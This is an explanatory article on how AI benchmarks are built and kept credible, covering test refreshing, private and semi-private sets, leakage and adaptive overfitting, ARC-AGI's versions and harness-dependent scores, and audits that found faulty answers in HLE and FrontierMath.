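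The owner has to make the questions harder as well as newer to leave room for scores to rise. LiveBench does this by replacing its easiest tasks first. *CP-Agent* (2026) describes a separate test, LiveCodeBench Pro, which draws on harder contests, including the International Olympiad in Informatics. But raising the difficulty makes it harder to compare scores over time. If the best score stays at 60% for a year, the owner needs a reference model or shared questions to tell whether the systems have stopped improving or have improved as fast as the questions got harder.

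### Pools that stop refreshing

LiveCodeBench also stopped receiving new problems. The table uses the release dates and totals that NVIDIA lists in its documentation.

| Release | Newest problems | Total problems | Added since the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | March 2024 | 400 | – |
| v2 | May 2024 | 511 | 111 |
| v3 | July 2024 | 612 | 101 |
| v4 | September 2024 | 713 | 101 |
| v5 | January 2025 | 880 | 167 |
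| v6 | April 2025 | 1,055 | 175 |

According to systems-analysis.ru, LiveCodeBench's official repository still had no release later than v6 on 10 July 2026. For a model with a training cutoff at the end of January 2025, at most about 175 problems are new, and for one with a cutoff after April 2025, none are. LiveCodeBench has therefore become a fixed public test for recent models. *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, still called it "continuously updated" in September 2026 while using release v6.

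LiveBench was active for longer. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) analysed results for 58 models on 21 tasks in seven categories in May 2026, so the owners had added to the original 18 tasks. New kinds of task also create work for other people. According to the *LiveBench* page of Inspect Evals, a public library of test code, an update may break the library's software if a new task needs a different scoring method.

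It is less clear which of the remaining pools still separate the best systems in late 2026. SWE-rebench collects tasks automatically, but its team has to run every new model. MathArena gets new problems whenever a contest is held, but those from easier contests may no longer separate the top models. ForecastBench depends most directly on regular updates. If its owners stopped adding questions, the outcomes of the existing ones would eventually all become known, leaving new models nothing to forecast.

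## Private test sets: keeping the items from developers

The owner of a private test set hides the items and usually publishes only a few samples to show the format, so the set doesn't need constant new items. The protection depends partly on where the tested system runs, because the system has to receive the questions to answer them.

### Who can see the items

| Arrangement | Who sees the items | How information escapes |
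|---|---|---|
| Fully private set, run offline | The owner and a few trusted partners | Scores from repeated submissions |
| Semi-private set, sent to a developer's servers | The owner, while the developer's servers receive the questions without the answers | Server logs and repeated submissions |
| Public practice set with a hidden counterpart of similar difficulty | Everyone sees the practice items, and only the owner sees the rest | Developers train on large numbers of similar items |
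| Public questions with answers that only the owner can score | Everyone sees the questions | Developers work out the answers themselves or learn from repeated submissions |

Running the test offline is safest, but entrants must hand over their whole system. Companies that sell access to a model rarely do that, so the best models usually aren't tested on fully private sets.

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation therefore keeps a second, semi-private set for models that run on their developers' servers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep any data from the test. It also leaves web search off, because a model that searched for a task would pass it to other websites. Even so, ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. Outsiders can't check that a company has deleted its logs.

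Developers can also gain access to test items by funding the test. OpenAI, for example, paid for the mathematics exam FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but says they get no access to its hidden tasks.

A public practice set helps the owner detect tuning, because a system trained on its items should score higher on them than on the hidden ones. ARC Prize monitors this gap and treats any narrowing as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked. The check stops working when scores approach the maximum, because the gap then shrinks whether or not anything has leaked.

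### How repeated scores give a hidden test away

A developer learns a little about the hidden answers from each score. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who has never seen them submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set scores about 50%, give or take 1.6 points, and the best of the 100 will probably score about 54%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to score higher. The developer flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all 100 sets are right slightly more often than wrong, and then answers each question by majority vote. For *k* random sets and *n* questions, with *k* much smaller than *n*, the vote should score about ½ + (1/π)√(*k*/*n*). That is 60% after 100 submissions, but the developer would still get only 50% on new questions.

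If developers keep every change that raises their score and drop every change that lowers it, some of the changes they keep will have helped only by chance. This is called adaptive overfitting. Because earlier scores shape later submissions, the test is no longer an independent measure of capability.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. If the best so far is 50% and the margin is 5 points, a random submission to the 1,000-question test has less than a one in 1,000 chance of producing a new score. An attacker can therefore rarely tell which random submissions to combine by majority vote. The drawback is that real improvements smaller than the margin aren't published either.

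Their worst-case guarantee is also loose for tests of this size. The possible error in the best published score grows roughly as (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which is about 23 percentage points here, even before multiplying by the constant factor. The method may work much better in practice.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed another filter in *The reusable holdout*. Their software scores each submission on both practice and hidden items. If the two scores are close, it returns the practice score, so the developer learns only that the hidden score is similar. Otherwise it returns the hidden score with random noise added. In a simulation with random labels, where no method could really beat 50%, reported accuracy rose above 60% with ordinary reuse of the hidden set but stayed near 50% with the filter.

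Actual competitions have shown less overfitting than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) studied more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one hidden set before a final test on another. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. AI companies also get far fewer attempts at a test like ARC-AGI than Kaggle entrants get in a contest. ARC Prize reports one run for each setting of a model and tells developers not to use its evaluations as a development tool.

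### GSM1k: a private twin of a public test

Researchers can measure leakage directly by writing a new version of a public test, keeping it private and seeing whether models do worse on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), most of them at the data company Scale AI, did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They tested models on GSM8k, a public set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and on a private version, GSM1k, for which people wrote 1,205 new problems without help from AI. The researchers matched the two sets on features such as the number of solution steps and how many people could solve the problems.

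Some models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, by up to 13 percentage points in the paper's first version and up to 8 points in a revised one. With tests of this size, chance alone could explain a gap of about 3 points for a model that scores 80%. The Phi and Mistral families had gaps at almost every model size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had little or no gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, so memorisation probably explains part of the difference.

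*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) later took the cheaper approach of changing the names and numbers in existing GSM8k problems. Most models did worse on the altered problems, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Both studies suggest that leakage added little to the strongest models' scores on school arithmetic. Leakage may matter more in programming, where answers are longer and harder to work out from scratch. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found leading models reproducing the original fixes from memory.

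### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI series has combined public, semi-private and fully private sets for longer than most tests. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, which relies on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting.

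ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, people spend about 30 seconds on a version 1 task and about 300 seconds on a version 2 task. The foundation tested the version 2 tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that humans could solve all of them. The semi-private and fully private sets each contain 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

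| Version | Date | System | Hidden set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Competition winner | Fully private | about 20% |
| 1 | 2024 | Competition entry | Fully private | 53.5% |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | Semi-private | 87.5% |
| 1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 97.5% |
| 2 | 2025 | Competition winner | Fully private | 24% |
| 2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 90.4% |

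The competition scores come from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, o3's result from Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the Opus 5 scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Scores on the two kinds of hidden set aren't directly comparable, because competition entries run offline with limited computing power. The 2025 winner used a model with only 4 billion parameters. o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's cost limit and needed far more computing power to reach 87.5%.

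Version 1 lasted so long because of the kind of task it set, not just the secrecy of its items. Ordinary language models improved at most other tests between 2019 and 2024 but still did poorly on this one, and scores jumped only when reasoning models arrived.

The foundation believes that training on similar tasks then weakened both versions, even though their hidden sets stayed private. A developer can have a model invent grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the model may have practised something close to every hidden task without seeing any of them.

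The foundation's published evidence is one passage of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files represent colours as numbers. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or say which number meant which colour, yet the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. It had clearly learned the format, but it could have done so from the public tasks. The passage doesn't show whether Google generated puzzles in bulk or how many points the model gained from knowing the format.

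### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation responded by changing the task and keeping a larger share of the items private. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for each private one. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. Its designers deliberately gave the private environments different rules from the public ones.

Each environment is a small turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. The first level works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

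To calibrate the games, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game without having seen it before. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, so its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that everyone can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all 10 players solved one public game, but only 6 of 12 solved another.

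The score also depends on efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A system can therefore complete the first three levels and still score only 10% on that game, or (6/15) × 25%, if it takes twice the baseline number of actions on each.

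The choice of baseline also affects the scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at release, 0.37%, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players. The April revision of the paper used a more typical successful player, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, taking first place. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier baseline wouldn't lower a score, so something else in the testing or reporting must also have changed.

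Scores on the semi-private set then rose quickly:

| Model | Official score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5's score, and Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's result on 3 September 2026, less than six months after the test's release.

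ARC Prize credits Opus 5's jump to better reasoning. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder points to Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller and it did no better than two rivals. On a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with training on similar games, but one other test can't show what Anthropic did, and both explanations could be partly true.

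### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize also reported 99.9% for Astra on the same semi-private set. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses older material when the conversation gets too long.

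OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for those features in July. With the official harness of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, and it lost its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. It could still see its recent moves and short notes but had to work out much of the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced its output to about a sixth of what it had been.

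The effect on Astra was larger:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The adapter run still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

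ARC Prize has good reason to reject harnesses built for the test. Researchers at Duke University built one with a few public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The adapter's features, however, are available to any customer, and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such general settings as fair if evaluators report them clearly, though he concedes that they make companies harder to compare.

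So the standard score is better for tracking progress between models, while the adapter score better shows what a customer can get from Astra. With the adapter, Astra has almost no room left to improve on the test, and extra reasoning no longer makes a visible difference. The 37 points that remain on the standard harness partly reflect how well a model performs after losing its private reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and it is already working on a fourth version of the test, according to Alberto.

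### SWE-bench Pro's three splits

SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in September 2025, applies a similar division to programming. It has 1,865 tasks in three parts:

- a public split of 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects
- a held-out split of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which Scale AI keeps unpublished
- a commercial split of 276 tasks from 18 private codebases belonging to start-ups, for which it publishes only scores

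The tasks in the held-out split are private, but they come from public projects whose code and past fixes are already online. A model may have learned that code and those fixes even if nobody leaked the test. Only the commercial split uses code that was never public. For the other two splits, Scale AI chose projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, hoping this would discourage companies from training on them.

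When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the commercial ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%. Chance could explain Opus 4.1's drop, but GPT-5's is too large for that. Leakage, harder code or less familiar code could each explain part of the difference. Unlike GSM1k, the commercial set was not written to match its public counterpart, so we can't tell from the gap how much each factor contributed.

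In July 2026 OpenAI audited the public tasks and estimated that about 30% are broken. It could do this because the tasks and their tests were public. If Scale AI built the other two splits in the same way, they may well contain similar faults, but an outside auditor would need Scale AI's permission to check.

### An index that rests mostly on private data

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of its combined index on 4 September 2026. It doubled the share of the index that rests on private data to 40%, to make the index harder for AI companies to game. It also added AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models work through multi-week office projects with thousands of files, and dropped the science exam GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it.

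Version 5.0, which followed in October, has nine tests. Artificial Analysis marks these five as private:

| Private test | What the model does | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Completes office projects | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions without inventing answers | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
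| AutomationBench-AA | Automates tasks in business software | 5% |

Private test sets together make up 60% of the index. If a developer's tuning added 10 points to every public score and nothing to the private ones, the index would rise by 4 points. It would have risen by 8 under version 4.1, which put 80% of the weight on public data.

However, "private" can mean different things. In September, Artificial Analysis counted CritPt as private because its solutions were hidden. If that is still the reason, only 50% of the index comes from questions that developers can't read in advance. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, even those questions are only semi-private in ARC Prize's sense, because the servers receive every question.

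### What outsiders can no longer check

Keeping a test private makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. For example, ARC-AGI-3's paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper better, but one model's scores can't settle the question. The answer matters because ARC Prize uses the gap between the two sets to judge whether a submitted result is credible. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only from the public set and gives a single total for each hidden set. Outsiders therefore can't look for faulty hidden games by checking which ones strong models unexpectedly fail.

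For the strongest models, hidden faults in test items may distort scores more than the leakage that secrecy prevents. Leading models scored almost the same on GSM8k and GSM1k, whereas OpenAI judged nearly a third of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken. These are different kinds of test, so the comparison is only suggestive. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturate much as public ones do.

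The owner of a private test can allow some outside checking by letting independent reviewers inspect the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics, but they review its methods and policy in general rather than each result. Its public code and game replays let outsiders check how it runs a test, though not whether the hidden games are sound. Publishing the items after a test is retired would allow a full audit, but by then people would already have relied on the scores.

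## Expert exams: writing questions at the edge of human knowledge

To get harder questions, test builders ask specialists to write ones that few people outside their field could answer. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), from late 2023, covers biology, physics and chemistry. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024, covers only mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from January 2025, covers more than a hundred subjects, including Biblical Hebrew and hummingbird anatomy.

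### From specialist to finished question

For all three exams, recruited specialists wrote questions with checkable answers, and other specialists reviewed them. The exams differed most in how their builders made sure the questions were hard.

| Step | GPQA | HLE | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Specialists in three sciences | Nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions | Expert mathematicians |
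| Questions | 448, including a harder "Diamond" set of 198 | 2,500 | 350, later cut to 338 |
| Answers | One of four options | 76% short answers, 24% multiple choice | Usually a number or formula |
| Check on difficulty | People from other fields try to answer with web access | Up to six AI models try to answer | Estimated time a researcher would need |
| Public questions | All 448 | All 2,500, with a separate private set | 12 |

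GPQA's builders tested their questions on people. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would score 25%. LabIndex, a website that catalogues AI tests, puts the specialists' score at 74% when discounting clear mistakes they later recognised.

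Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, which keeps only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. LabIndex lists the experts' score on this set as 81.3%. Applying the rule strictly would make that score 100%, so the builders must have allowed exceptions. The 81.3% is also not an independent measure of expert ability, because the experts' answers helped decide which questions went in.

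The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which organised Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), screened questions by testing them on AI models (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). A writer entered a question, and models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried to answer it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, because that answer might have been a guess. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.

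People with graduate degrees then reviewed each of these questions one to three times, mainly to help the writer make it precise. Organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set, but they did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors. They also looked closely at questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those that people could easily look up.

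FrontierMath's problems take much longer to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and that the hardest take several days. The original exam had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. A model can run calculations in Python before it submits its answer as a short program.

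### Why filtering against models collects faulty questions

Exam builders discard every draft question that current models get right, which raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose specialists write 1,000 drafts, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer in the key. If the models solve 90% of the 950 sound drafts, 95 of those survive. Nearly all of the 50 faulty drafts survive too, because a model almost never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The exam then has about 145 questions, and about 50 of them (34%) are faulty.

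If a fraction *e* of drafts have wrong answer keys and models solve a fraction *s* of the sound ones, the faulty share of the drafts left after filtering is *e*/(*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)). With 5% wrong keys, that share is 9.5% when models solve half the sound drafts, 34% when they solve 90%, and 84% when they solve 99%. As models improve, the share of faulty questions in new exams therefore rises even if the writers are just as careful.

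Reviewers can remove many of the faulty questions. If they catch 40 of the 50 questions with wrong answer keys and reject no sound ones, the faulty share drops from 34% to 9.5%. But a reviewer can't catch a mistake in a specialist's calculation without redoing it, and HLE's five-minute review limit rarely left time for that.

About 13,000 of HLE's 70,000 attempts (19%) passed the model filter and went to reviewers. If 5% of all attempts had wrong answer keys, those 3,500 would have made up 27% of the questions reviewers received. The true figure may have been quite different, since many attempts were probably revisions of the same question.

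The organisers encouraged writers to revise a question, for example by adding more options, when a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning. This removes lucky guesses, but a writer who keeps changing a question until every model fails may end up with unclear wording or a trick. In the Hacker News discussion *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus gives the example of a question that asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The expected answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have only ever made a few atoms.

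GPQA Diamond's filter helps remove questions with wrong answer keys because it requires experts to agree with the key. If two experts each had an independent 10% chance of making the same mistake as the question's writer, only 1% of wrong keys would survive. But experts trained in the same field may make the same mistakes, so more could survive. LabIndex reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid.

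### Audits of HLE

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed the problem when it tested its agents on HLE. It then used an agent and independent experts to check all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research supported about half of the official answers and directly contradicted about 30%. The other 20% or so depended on how one read the question. In a passage quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, FutureHouse put the contradicted share at 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points, and blamed the incentives used to build the exam.

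HLE's organisers ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions, using several reviewers per question and letting the original writer reply to objections. Experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of the questions. Counting every question with at least one dissenting expert would have raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. For the exam as a whole, the organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% from a sample of 200 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 20%.

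Phan and colleagues argue that some answers come from a writer's own laboratory work, which a literature search can't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. These are fair reasons why one reviewer may wrongly reject a sound question. But a writer who defends a question has a stake in keeping it, so the 18% may be too low. Even this lower figure means that nearly one answer in five was in doubt after all the reviews.

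In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question and answer, models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some of the repaired questions probably had correct answer keys, because the researchers also corrected worked solutions and notation.

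Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those questions account for the whole overall gain, they made up roughly a quarter of the exam (18% to 33%). But the checking may have favoured questions that models can solve, because an answer is easier to certify when several models reach it independently.

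HLE now exists in several versions. FutureHouse released Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of vetted questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*), and HLE's organisers introduced HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections and new questions. Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's index includes HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and makes up 10% of the index. A model could score several points higher only because it was tested on a corrected version, so an HLE score means little unless the developer names the version.

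### FrontierMath's corrections

Experts vetted FrontierMath's problems, but it still had more errors than HLE's organisers found in their own test. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems. In one, the grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, and only two models solved the corrected version. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both, which raised its score on the 48-problem private test by about four percentage points.

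Epoch AI then used AI models to review the entire exam. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers went through the results, and Epoch released a second version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

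In Tier 4 alone, 19 of the 50 problems had errors. If each of these errors caused the grader to reject a correct answer, the highest possible score on the first version was 62%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the new version but their ranking stayed similar. The errors therefore distorted estimates of the models' mathematical ability more than they distorted comparisons between models.

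The difficulty and secrecy of the problems probably explain more of the errors than filtering against models does. When a problem takes days to solve, its writer has many chances to make a mistake, and a reviewer has a strong reason not to work through it in full. Because the problems were secret, outsiders couldn't report mistakes, whereas with HLE they could. Many of the errors were found only after models became good enough at mathematics to help look for them, and by then the exam was close to the end of its useful life.

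### Score histories

| Exam | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Late 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% |
| GPQA Diamond | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | September 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% |
| HLE, text only | Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% |
| HLE, all questions | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% |
| HLE, text only | September 2026 | Best system | 61.4% |
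| FrontierMath Tier 4, v1 | July 2025 | Best system | about 5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, v1 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI considers GPQA a success because it lasted about two years, until the winter of 2025. Scores jumped when OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out, but they could still rise further. Burnham credits the effort that went into the questions, which many experts reviewed and tried out on each other.

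Since then the top scores have hardly moved. Between December 2025 and April 2026, developers reported scores of 93.2% to 94.4% for six models, a difference of about two questions, according to There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* shows the three best models within one point of each other on 1 September 2026. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has stopped running the exam on new models.

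The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, missed 9 of the 198 questions. If 8% of the questions (about 16) are invalid, the model matched the answer key on at least 7 of them, perhaps by luck or from memory. The 8% figure could also be too high, or could include ambiguous questions whose expected answer a good reader can still guess.

HLE has lasted longer than its organisers expected. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score on Scale AI's leaderboard was still 46.4% on 1 May 2026, according to Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*. If 15% of the answers are wrong, the effective ceiling is about 85%, more than 20 points above the September score of 61.4%. Artificial Analysis nevertheless replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its index before HLE saturated, and now lists the full exam as a legacy test.

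The first HLE scores also depended on which models were used to filter the questions. GPT-4o and o1 had failed most of the questions during collection but scored 2.7% and 8.0%, because a model's answers vary between attempts. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were not used in the filter, scored 8.5% and 13.4%. They were tested only on the text questions, but some of their lead probably arose because the builders had selected questions that other models failed.

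Of these exams, FrontierMath went from nearly unsolved to almost completely solved the fastest. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, or 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4, and Epoch called the tier saturated. The corrections to the problems explain little of the rise. Even if 38% of the original problems were unsolvable as written, the 5% score from July 2025 would have been only about 8% of the solvable ones. A higher text limit explains another part of the rise. In November 2025 Epoch let models use ten times as much text per problem because more and more of them were running out.

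Scores on Tiers 1–3 rose similarly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% in mid-2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% later that year, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version in June 2026. Fable did about equally well on Tier 4, so the extra difficulty Epoch had built into that top tier hardly affected the best models' scores anymore.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. Under their agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and it received that permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI reported in that announcement that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved about 2% of the problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that contributors had not known about the funding. Most had the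 impression that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed much of this. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch admitted that the agreement would have allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and promised to disclose future arrangements of this kind from the start. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

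Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the 50 withheld problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Suspicion grew when Epoch tested o3-mini and got 11%, while OpenAI had announced scores of up to 25% or more. Someone on Epoch's side commented under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that nobody outside OpenAI could get the higher performance from the model. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Any of these could produce the gap even if OpenAI hadn't trained the model on the answers.

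The withheld problems are a weak check. OpenAI has the problem statements, so its staff could solve them. The comparison can also detect only a large advantage. If a model scores around 50%, its scores on the 50 withheld problems and the other 250 would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to be clearly more than noise.

Anthropic has no access to OpenAI's FrontierMath problems, yet its Claude Fable 5 led both parts of the corrected exam in June 2026. High scores therefore don't require access, though this result can't show whether access ever helped OpenAI. Trust suffered lasting damage because outsiders had to rely on a verbal promise from a company whose own products were being tested.

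### Do high scores show expert-level ability?

*Nature* published the HLE paper in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Phan and colleagues say a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research.

There is good evidence for the limited claim. On GPQA Diamond, models beat specialists answering questions in their own field, and each model did so in three fields. Burnham argues that the result carries over to similar questions, so such a model will probably solve a self-contained, graduate-level science problem unless its developer trained it on the test. By September 2026 the best systems also correctly answered most of HLE's text questions, which no single person could do across a hundred subjects.

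That breadth makes it hard to compare a model's score with expert performance. A score of 61% could mean that a model is somewhat weaker than specialists in every field, or stronger in some and far weaker in others. HLE's organisers measured how often experts disagree with the answer key, which doesn't show how a panel of specialists would score on the exam. Some questions also test obscure facts or local customs, which are a small part of expertise.

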